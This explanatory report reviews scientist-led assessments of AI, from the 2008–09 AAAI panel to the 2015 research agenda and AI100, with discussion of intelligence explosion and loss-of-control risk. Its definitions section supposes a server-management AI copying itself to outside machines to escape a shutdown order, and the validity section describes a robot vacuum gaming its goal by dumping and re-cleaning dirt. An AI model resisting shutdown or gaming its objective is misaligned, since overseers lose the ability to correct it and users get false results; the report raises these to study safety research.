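# Scientist-Led Assessments of AI, from the 2008–09 AAAI Panel to the One Hundred Year Study

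## What these assessments are and how they reach their conclusions

A scientist-led assessment is a report in which researchers, rather than a government or a company, judge the state, prospects and risks of a technology. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written such reports since 2008, when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI. The longest-running effort since then is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a programme at Stanford University that issues a report about every five years, with three so far, in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

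These assessments are "scientist-led" in that scientists made the judgments, and most of the authors build AI systems or study their effects. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the second AI100 report, openly offers an "insider's" perspective. Insiders can tell a solid result from a staged demonstration, but they also have a stake in the field. Eric Horvitz, the AAAI president who convened the 2008 panel, worked at Microsoft Research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had 26 authors, three of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

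The International AI Safety Report is a borderline case of a scientist-led assessment. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, and its secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). But Bengio and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the experts who write it had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, whose role Bengio, the report's chair, limits to technical feedback.

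### Why AI researchers began to write them

The first panel responded to a debate that had developed largely outside AI research. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had written of a coming "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its terms of reference for the panel, AAAI cited Vinge, mentioned films about machines that escape control, and asked for a response to such fears. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that some members sensed "a perception of urgency by non-experts". They added that AI scientists tended to find the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

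Because of this origin, the assessments were meant both to find out whether the fears had substance and to calm the public if they had none. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the founding memo of AI100, wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, hoped that the first AI100 report would replace ideas taken from science fiction with a realistic picture. Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that commissioned that report, and Peter Stone chaired the panel that wrote it. A group that sets out to reassure people may still be right, but it may also have looked harder for reasons not to worry than for reasons to worry.

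After 2012 the pressure came from inside the field. That year a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Brundage and colleagues report that within about five years the best systems went from labelling about 70% of the test images correctly to 98%, compared with 95% for people. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from five years after the AAAI panel, the panel's other chair, Bart Selman, described a changed mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Decades of work on planning and reasoning had assumed that something else would give a program a description of its surroundings, and this had now become possible. He also pointed to larger data sets, more computing power and company money on a scale new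 to the field.

The people who write these assessments have been badly surprised by their own subject at least once. According to an aside in those slides, the core ideas of deep learning date from the mid-1980s, but the field did not predict deep learning's success, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks altogether.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark argued in *Research priorities* (2015) that recent progress made it timely to study how AI could benefit society as well as how to make it more capable. Horvitz had concluded that the AAAI panel's questions were too large for a single sitting, and proposed a study lasting a century. That study, AI100, started in December 2014. Its Standing Committee, whose rotating members set the questions and recruit the authors, expected to spend several years preparing. Grosz and Stone recall that within months AI was entering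 daily life so fast that the committee shortened the schedule. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016.

Governments joined in after the Bletchley summit. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *International AI Safety Report published* (2026). The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, followed in November 2026 under the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced his talk on the report's findings.

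| Year | Document | Convener | Authors | Kind of evidence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI panel, interim report | AAAI's president | 2 chairs, for a panel of 25 | Closed deliberation | Weigh fears about AI's long-term future and pick topics for study |
| 2015 | *Research priorities* | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 3 | Research agenda | List the work needed to make AI reliable and beneficial |
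| 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | AI100 Standing Committee | 17 | Expert forecast | Project AI's effects on North American city life over 15 years |
| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge | 26 | Workshop and scenarios | Anticipate attacks that use AI, and propose defences |
| 2021 | *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* | AI100 Standing Committee | 17 | Standing questions | Take stock of AI five years after the first report |
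| 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Governments at the Bletchley summit | About 100 | Evidence synthesis | Summarise the science on general-purpose AI and its risks |
| Feb. 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | The same governments | Over 100 | Evidence synthesis | Bring that summary up to date |
| Nov. 2026 | *AI Goes Mainstream* | AI100 Standing Committee | Study Panel under Michael Wooldridge | Standing questions | Answer the 2021 questions again |

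### The dangers and their names

The statistician I. J. Good described an **intelligence explosion** in 1965. If people built a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task, it could design a better machine than people could, because designing machines is an intellectual task. That machine could design a still better one, and ability would rise very fast. David McAllester, who led the AAAI subgroup on these questions, described a simpler version to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow's post *The Singularity* (2009) describes it as an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better computer.

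Whether intelligence explodes depends on how much each round of improvement adds. If every round adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first gain, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. If the gains hold steady or grow, the sum has no upper limit. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Some AAAI panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which was reasonable because the term can cover both shrinking gains and steady or growing ones.

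A **superintelligence** is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A single system that outdid the leading physicists, lawyers and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats the world champion does not, because it can only play chess.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a program that runs a company's servers might respond to a shutdown order by copying itself to outside machines where nobody can reach it. Early writers usually tied this danger to superintelligence, but the definition does not require it. Horvitz noted that people had imagined both a sudden loss of control and a slow, insidious one.

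Brundage and colleagues define **malicious use** loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". A simple case is a fraudster who clones a woman's voice and phones her parents to ask for money. The harm comes from a person's intention, and the software does what its user wants.

**Catastrophic risk** is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, whatever its cause. The voice fraud is malicious use but not a catastrophe. A failure of electricity and payments across a whole country for weeks would be a catastrophe, whether it happened because criminals used AI to cause it or because operators lost control of an AI system.

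### Kinds of evidence

The documents in the table are based on very different methods, and each method limited what could be found out.

In a closed deliberation, a small group talks in private and publishes a summary. The AAAI panel worked by email and phone for several months, then met for two days. Such discussion is good at exposing weak arguments, since each member faces objections from people who know the subject. But it produces no new data, it is likely to leave assumptions that all members share unchallenged, and outsiders cannot see who disagreed or how strongly.

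A research agenda lists problems worth working on. Its authors can identify gaps in knowledge without predicting anything, which makes it hard to refute. Readers can check later whether anyone took up the work and whether the problems proved real, but they cannot learn from the agenda how large a danger is.

Forecasters take more risk because they make claims about a given period. The 2016 panel reviewed the previous fifteen years in eight areas of city life and projected the next fifteen. Experts who work this way can spot trends already under way, but they are worse at anticipating sudden breaks. According to Grosz and Stone, the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. That is sensible when predicting the most likely future, but it made the panel even less able to anticipate sudden breaks and largely excluded catastrophes,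 which are unlikely, from the start. The focus on cities also excluded military uses.

Scenario workshops take the opposite approach. For the 2018 report, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at Oxford and worked on how people might use AI to do harm. Such a group can find possibilities that specialists in any one field would miss, but it cannot determine how probable they are, and a vivid story can easily seem more likely than it is. The report covered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents and races between competitors, though it described some of those threats as urgent.

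AI100's standing questions allow answers to be compared over time. The 2021 panel answered twelve of them, plus two that came out of workshops, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021). The 2026 panel answered the same twelve and compared its answers with those from 2021, according to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). An answer may have changed because the world did, or because the Standing Committee recruited people with different views. Fixed questions can also miss developments that nobody foresaw when the committee wrote them, so each round should leave room for extra topics.

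The table leaves out surveys because this report uses them as a check on the panels. Asking hundreds of researchers the same question shows how widely their opinions vary, which a panel's agreed text tends to hide. The answers depend on how the question is worded and who chooses to reply. Even a perfect survey measures only what researchers believe, and they may all be wrong about the future of AI.

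In an evidence synthesis, the authors draw their conclusions from a documented review of published research and state how strong the evidence is. Readers can trace a claim back to the studies behind it, which they can't do with a private discussion. But a synthesis has to wait for researchers to run and publish studies, so its coverage is weakest for the newest systems and for results that companies keep private.

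Unlike these methods, hindsight scoring tests whether a judgment was correct. Someone lists a report's predictions and scores each one against what happened, using rules set beforehand.

### Four things a panel may say about a danger

A panel may say how likely a danger is, how soon it could come, whether systems able to cause it already exist, or what people should do about it. Readers and panels often confuse these claims, although different evidence counts against each.

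Horvitz and Selman wrote of "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Statements of likelihood like this are hard to test. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 100 every year. The chance of getting through the seventeen years from 2009 to 2026 without it is then 0.99^17, or about 84%. Seventeen years without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with either a negligible risk or one that most people would find alarming.

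A forecaster can be confident that something will happen without knowing when. McAllester told Fortnow that computers would definitely out-think humans one day, possibly within a couple of decades, but he would not commit to a date. A forecaster can also be just as confident about the next fifteen years and have no view on the fifty after them.

Claims about existing systems are the easiest to check, but they also go out of date the fastest. The AAAI chairs wrote in 2009 about criminals and hostile governments using AI advances that "to our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred". Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". Taken literally, the phrase means only that nobody had built one. Most readers will understand it to mean that nobody is going to, which is a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

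Advice does not follow automatically from any of the other three. The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do. These positions are consistent because a small precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster. Conversely, by the time of his slides, Selman found that more AI researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but with "no consensus on what should be done". He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the existing technologies behind them, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

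## Closed deliberation: the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–09

Eric Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008, as president of AAAI, because he thought the field would have to respond to talk of superintelligent machines "sooner or later". He gave his reasons in John Markoff's front-page New York Times story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), without pointing to any new result in AI. He said that technologists were taking the place of religion and that their ideas reminded him of the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will one day lift the faithful into heaven.

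### Members, brief and meeting

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and 23 others joined them. It was a strong group that included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team whose driverless car won a desert race in 2005, and Andrew Ng, who would help start Google's deep-learning group two years after the panel met. Nearly all the members were computer scientists, most of them at universities. The closest to an exception was Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody came from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral constraints into what machines decide. They had an interest in saying this because they had published a book on the subject, but the membership list supports their claim.

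AAAI asked Horvitz and Selman's panel to respond to public fears and to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, including machines that match or surpass human abilities. It also asked for predictions, an assessment of the economic, legal and ethical effects, and proposals for steps people could take in advance. One open question was whether the field needed guidelines for research, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. In *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blogger compared the panel's terms of reference with the newspaper coverage and was impressed that the official mission was more ambitious than the coverage had suggested.

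The published findings fall well short of that mission. They contain no dates, and the chairs took no position on guidelines or policies.

The meeting took place on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who later led the work on the first AI100 report, are not in it.

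The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, chose Asilomar partly for its association with a 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. They joked that they had picked it mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. The biologists had halted some of their own experiments over possible hazards, and the 1975 meeting produced guidelines for continuing the work. In both cases, Horvitz and Selman said, scientists were taking responsibility for the effects of their work. They also hoped their panel's report would be as crisp and readable as the one from 1975.

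But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had needed to act urgently because they had only just learned to modify genetic material, and they met during a moratorium. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Selman later added a practical difference: the DNA experiments put researchers and the public at immediate risk, and physical containment went a significant way towards dealing with it. He also recalled that the AI panel generally felt that developments deserved careful study but not immediate action, and that the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist.

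The contrast with 1975 is fair but limited. It explains why the panel did not propose a moratorium, since there was no particular experiment to stop. But the biologists' urgency came from something they could already do, while the AAAI panel had to judge something nobody could do yet, and the absence of a present hazard doesn't show how far away a future one is.

### What the three subgroups concluded

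David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, as well as research on behavioural rules for autonomous systems in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. They thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many nearer-term problems and opportunities.

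Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to promote AI's benefits and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

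That reassurance is the best-known part of the report, but the same subgroup also shared a sense that the field needed research on better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". The chairs gave the purpose as minimizing "unexpected outcomes", a modest description of the technical side of keeping control. Testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. A controller with 50 on/off inputs can face 2^50 combinations, roughly a million billion, and testing a million of them every second would take about 36 years. Verification means proving that a system stays within certain limits whatever the input, without trying each case.

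The panelists who wanted "intelligence explosion" better defined also proposed classifying the different ways machine intelligence might accelerate. The chairs expected this work to show how likely these processes were and what risks each variant carried. This is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach, because if researchers still had to define the phenomenon before they could estimate its likelihood, they had little basis for telling the public it was unlikely.

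McAllester, who chaired the discussion of an intelligence explosion, disagreed with the prevailing view and expected one to happen, though the chairs' report does not indicate this. He described two milestones to Lance Fortnow. The first, "operational sentience", would come when people could converse easily with computers, and they would notice it when automated help systems became really helpful. Later, computers would be fun to talk to. Machines would not be able to do everything humans can until the second milestone, the chain reaction of self-improvement.

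Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on what the chairs called "shorter-term challenges". AAAI had originally assigned it the topic of the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the report gives no timing. The subgroup recommended more work on using AI to protect privacy, so that a service could adapt to a user without exposing personal data. It also wanted machines that work well alongside people, pass control back and forth smoothly, and can explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are.

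This subgroup also gave the panel's sharpest warning, that criminals, organizations or hostile governments might use advances in AI for malicious ends. Computer viruses and worms could start to learn and reason, drawing on the growing number of channels that carry information about people. Such a program might study a person or company for a long time and then do something damaging, possibly in secret. The New York Times reported that the scientists paid particular attention to crime. They asked, for example, what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passes for a human voice, and what would happen if someone used AI to mine personal information from smartphones. They also said that some existing worms and viruses had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence because nobody could exterminate them.

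The chairs recommended starting on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts", and named security, cryptography, user modelling (software that infers what a person knows and wants) and intrusion detection (looking for signs of a break-in on a computer network). This was good advice, because defences take time to build and attackers give no warning. The panel was less cautious about loss of control. It had no incident to point to in either case, but it recommended preparing for crime anyway, while for loss of control it recommended research and public reassurance. One could reasonably argue, though the chairs did not, that the malware warning needed only one new assumption because criminals already wrote viruses, whereas an intelligence explosion needed several.

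David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the subgroup on ethical and legal issues. Its members considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. They asked whether existing law could cope, and in particular who should be liable when an autonomous system causes damage that nobody foresaw. They also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had built one, a voice-based system that asked patients about their symptoms. According to the New York Times, it responded to a mother whose child had diarrhoea with "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was wonderful, because "I have no time for that."

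The subgroup left these questions open and recommended more research involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. It was right to seek expertise it lacked, but AAAI could have invited some of these people to Asilomar.

### The briefing, the press and the final report

The panel presented its work publicly on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session moderated by Horvitz and Selman, with six panelists. The six included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

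Markoff's story appeared ten days later, before the chairs' report was out, so most readers saw it first. It opened by saying that scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI were debating whether to limit research. The Week's *When robots outsmart us*, a digest of press comment, went further, reporting that AAAI was considering self-imposed limits on technology that could "run amok". The idea of limits may have come from Horvitz's remark to Markoff that some research might belong in a high-security laboratory. The chairs' report, dated August 2009, does not propose limiting research or technology.

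Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the newspaper story "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". But some of the framing came from Horvitz, the panel's organizer. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* suggested that Markoff might have taken the history of the singularity from Wikipedia, and Markoff replied in the comments that he got it from his interview with Horvitz.

The newspaper account and the chairs' report also differ in substance. According to The New York Times, the researchers agreed that robots that could kill on their own already existed or soon would, and they saw a legitimate concern that AI would destroy a widening range of jobs. The chairs mention the targeting of weapons once, as an example of a high-stakes decision, and do not mention jobs. The two accounts agree on superintelligence. Markoff wrote that the group "generally discounted" both a highly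 centralized superintelligence and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. But someone could reject both scenarios and still take recursive self-improvement seriously.

AAAI appears never to have published the panel's final report. Markoff told his readers to expect a report later in 2009, and an interim report of a few pages came out in August. In it, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued", and they kept that sentence when they reprinted the text in the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. AAAI's page for the panel, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, still offers only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, and Microsoft Research lists the report under its interim title.

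The interim text was a "high-level summarization" of "several findings", so readers could reasonably assume that the full version would include the arguments.

### Was there an argument for the reassurance?

The subgroup had recommended "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort. People who worried about AI risk looked for this rationale, and some complained in online forums that the panel had published nothing to justify its position. The complaint is mostly correct. The chairs reported that members had reviewed the literature on the intelligence explosion, but did not identify any step in I. J. Good's argument that the members rejected or explain why they rejected it.

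They did give one reason for the skepticism, the disappointing pace of the field, though they mentioned it in the passage on Asilomar and did not present it as a defence. Slow progress is evidence about timing. If fifty years of work had produced only narrow programs, a machine able to redesign itself was probably not a few years away.

Slow progress is a much weaker argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely ever to happen. An explosion would by definition break with the earlier pace of progress, so that pace is weak evidence about whether one can happen. Disappointment is also a poor measure of speed because it depends on people's hopes, and the founders of AI had hoped for a great deal. The chairs themselves listed several trends that pointed the other way: AI methods were improving, companies were adopting them at an accelerating rate, and toolkits were giving developers outside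 research access to sophisticated techniques.

Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, pressed this point in a reply printed with Horvitz and Selman's text in 2012. He thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. People who have not seen a breakthrough, he argued, inevitably think of AI in terms of the narrow systems they know, although one "may very well occur in the not so distant future". He expected it to come from ideas about the brain and gave deep learning as an example of a promising niche. Dismissing the possibility of human-level machines, he warned, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He preferred to assume that such machines were plausible and ask how long people could control them and how to keep them from adversaries.

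Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a singularity the panel had doubted, was much milder in the same book. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it was the best way to secure a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because he expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

Bill Hibbard (2010) raised a different objection in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*. He accepted that humans might keep control of intelligent machines, but he worried about which humans would have that control, since machines that obey their owners could still cause mass unemployment, invade people's privacy and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, arguing that the mind has a physical basis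 and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. He wanted regulation, treaties and a public debate, and he feared that assurances about control would leave people thinking there was nothing to discuss.

McAllester, like Hibbard, assumed that humans are "just fancy computers", and Fortnow disputed this premise when he heard it from McAllester. Fortnow believed that people reason and are aware of themselves in ways no computer can match, and concluded that there would never be a singularity. Commenters on his blog immediately asked him what, precisely, a brain does that a computer cannot. Readers could see what this disagreement was about, but they could not tell why the panel was skeptical. The reason might have been a belief that minds are not computations, a belief that each round of self-improvement would yield less than the last, or only an expectation that none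 of it would happen soon.

### What the discussion could establish

Meeting in private let researchers admit doubts about their own field without reading them in the newspaper the next day. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had gone in very optimistic, thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off, but that the meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives. The group could also speak with authority about what existing systems could do. The fact that 25 leading researchers saw no program close to escaping human control in 2009 was good evidence that none existed.

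The panelists' agreement about the future deserves less weight because they were so alike. Suppose each panelist's estimate of some risk equals the true value plus an error, and the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of N such estimates is then only as reliable as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 25 people and a fairly low ρ of 0.2, that is about 4.3 independent estimates. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5. Nobody measured the correlation on the AAAI panel, but its members had read the same literature and lived through the same disappointments. If the slow pace of the field misled one of them, it probably misled many. A few well-informed people from elsewhere would have added more than another dozen AI professors. AAAI has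 kept drawing on the same circle. The member list that AAAI (2025) published for a new presidential panel on the future of AI research includes at least seven of the original 25, including both chairs.

It is uncertain how far the panel agreed. In 2015 Barbara Grosz summarized its findings in slides about Horvitz's AI100. She listed "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption, loss of control and utopian or dystopian futures, and did not mention overall skepticism. Her summary and the description of overall skepticism could both be accurate if most members were skeptical and a minority was not. But they give different impressions of how settled the question was, and there are no published votes or minutes to show which is closer to the truth.

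Outsiders also cannot tell whether the panel foresaw deep learning. In her slides, Grosz listed among the findings technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with "deep learning" as the example. If the panelists named it in 2009, they anticipated the most important development of the next decade three years before a deep learning system won the ImageNet contest. But Grosz may have chosen the example in 2015, with hindsight. The interim report does not mention deep learning.

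The panel could have avoided much of this without giving up its privacy. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed a scheme for classifying predictions about AI and tools for judging them, and tried them on five well-known cases, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field to a book by Kurzweil. Such work needs a definite claim or a stated argument, and "low likelihood" with no period attached is neither. The chairs could have asked every member for an anonymous estimate of the chance of large-scale loss of control by, say, 2030 and 2060, with a one-sentence explanation, and printed all 25 replies on a single page.

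## A research agenda: the 2015 priorities for robust and beneficial AI

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had started work the year before, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, then wrote a research agenda with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They drew on comments from attendees.

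Like the AAAI panel, the conference was closed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers kept the media out and barred attendees from sharing one another's remarks without permission. But they invited a much wider range of people, and the roughly 70 attendees included economists, lawyers and philosophers. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's chairs, helped to organize the meeting, and three people who had commented on their panel from outside (Bill Hibbard, Vernor Vinge and Wendell Wallach) also attended. The speakers at a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" included Selman, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before.

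### The open letter and the grants

A four-paragraph open letter followed within a week, with the agenda attached. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI has made remarkable progress in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. It explains that once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and so leads to more improvement. It suggests that AI might even help to end disease and poverty. It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which it sums up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and says that people can start on this research at once. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and comes closest when it refers to "potential pitfalls".

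CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 scientists and safety researchers were among the first signatories. The total eventually reached 11,251, but it mixes AI professors with investors and physicists, so the names are more informative. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had done much to develop deep learning; all three founders of the AI company DeepMind; and Michael Wooldridge, who would lead the 2026 AI100 report. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, also signed.

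Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. He gave the signatures as his reason, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). On 1 July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Up to $6 million of this was to come from Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's donation for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. Its own totals for the round differ. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant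 Program*, gives $6.5 million.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also describes the smaller projects. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wanted to build systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee and either act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans worked on software that learns what people want from what they do. Existing methods assumed that people choose optimally, so software using them might conclude that someone who puts off seeing the dentist wants bad teeth. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

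When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half, the institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or joined. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and that nine others were promising enough to have been worth funding directly. They had also become more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it, which a count of papers would not reveal. The letter also had some influence beyond the grants. It was part of the reason an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's own calls for proposals.

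### The short-term agenda

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a repost of a 2015 AI Magazine article, starts with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and office workers. They asked which policies would help people who no longer had work, and noted that some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar, had lived without needing to work. They also suspected that GDP per person might be a poor measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

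"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" listed liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists under law and ethics. In one of its examples, self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, and their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also raised the questions of how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and costly damage to property, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons.

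The computer science part has four headings, each for a different way in which a system can fail.

**Verification** addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" by proof rather than testing. Russell and colleagues gave the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which was proved not to crash or perform unsafe operations. Such proof is much harder for a program that learns. In the simplest case, a learner chooses from H possible rules one that fits all its examples. To be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, with at most a chance δ that the guarantee fails, it needs about (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples. A controller with 50 on/off inputs and a yes/no output has 2^50 possible inputs. If nothing is known about the right rule, H is 2 to the power 2^50, and 99% accuracy requires about 70 times as many examples as there are possible inputs. The guarantee is useless unless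 someone can rule out most of the rules in advance. Russell and colleagues made the general point that the sample sizes were prohibitive even in unrealistically simple settings.

**Validity** concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It gives no protection if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what people wanted. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

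**Security** means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating a system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software disclosed the year before. The paper suggests that better-verified software could remove many such flaws and that AI could help find the rest.

**Control** concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For instance, a self-driving car needs a safe way to return control to a driver who may not be paying attention.

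### The long-term agenda

The second half of the agenda uses the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, but did not estimate it. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which the expert was right.

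"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued mainly by analogy with home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Research that costs c is worth paying for if p × L × r > c, where p is the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and r the fraction of the risk that the research removes. Suppose the research costs $7 million and the loss would be $10 trillion. If r is one in ten thousand, the research pays for itself once p exceeds 0.7%. If r is one in a million, p has to exceed 70%. The paper gave no estimate of r. A home insurer pays out after a fire, but research may turn out to be useless, which Open Philanthropy called the most significant risk to its own grant.

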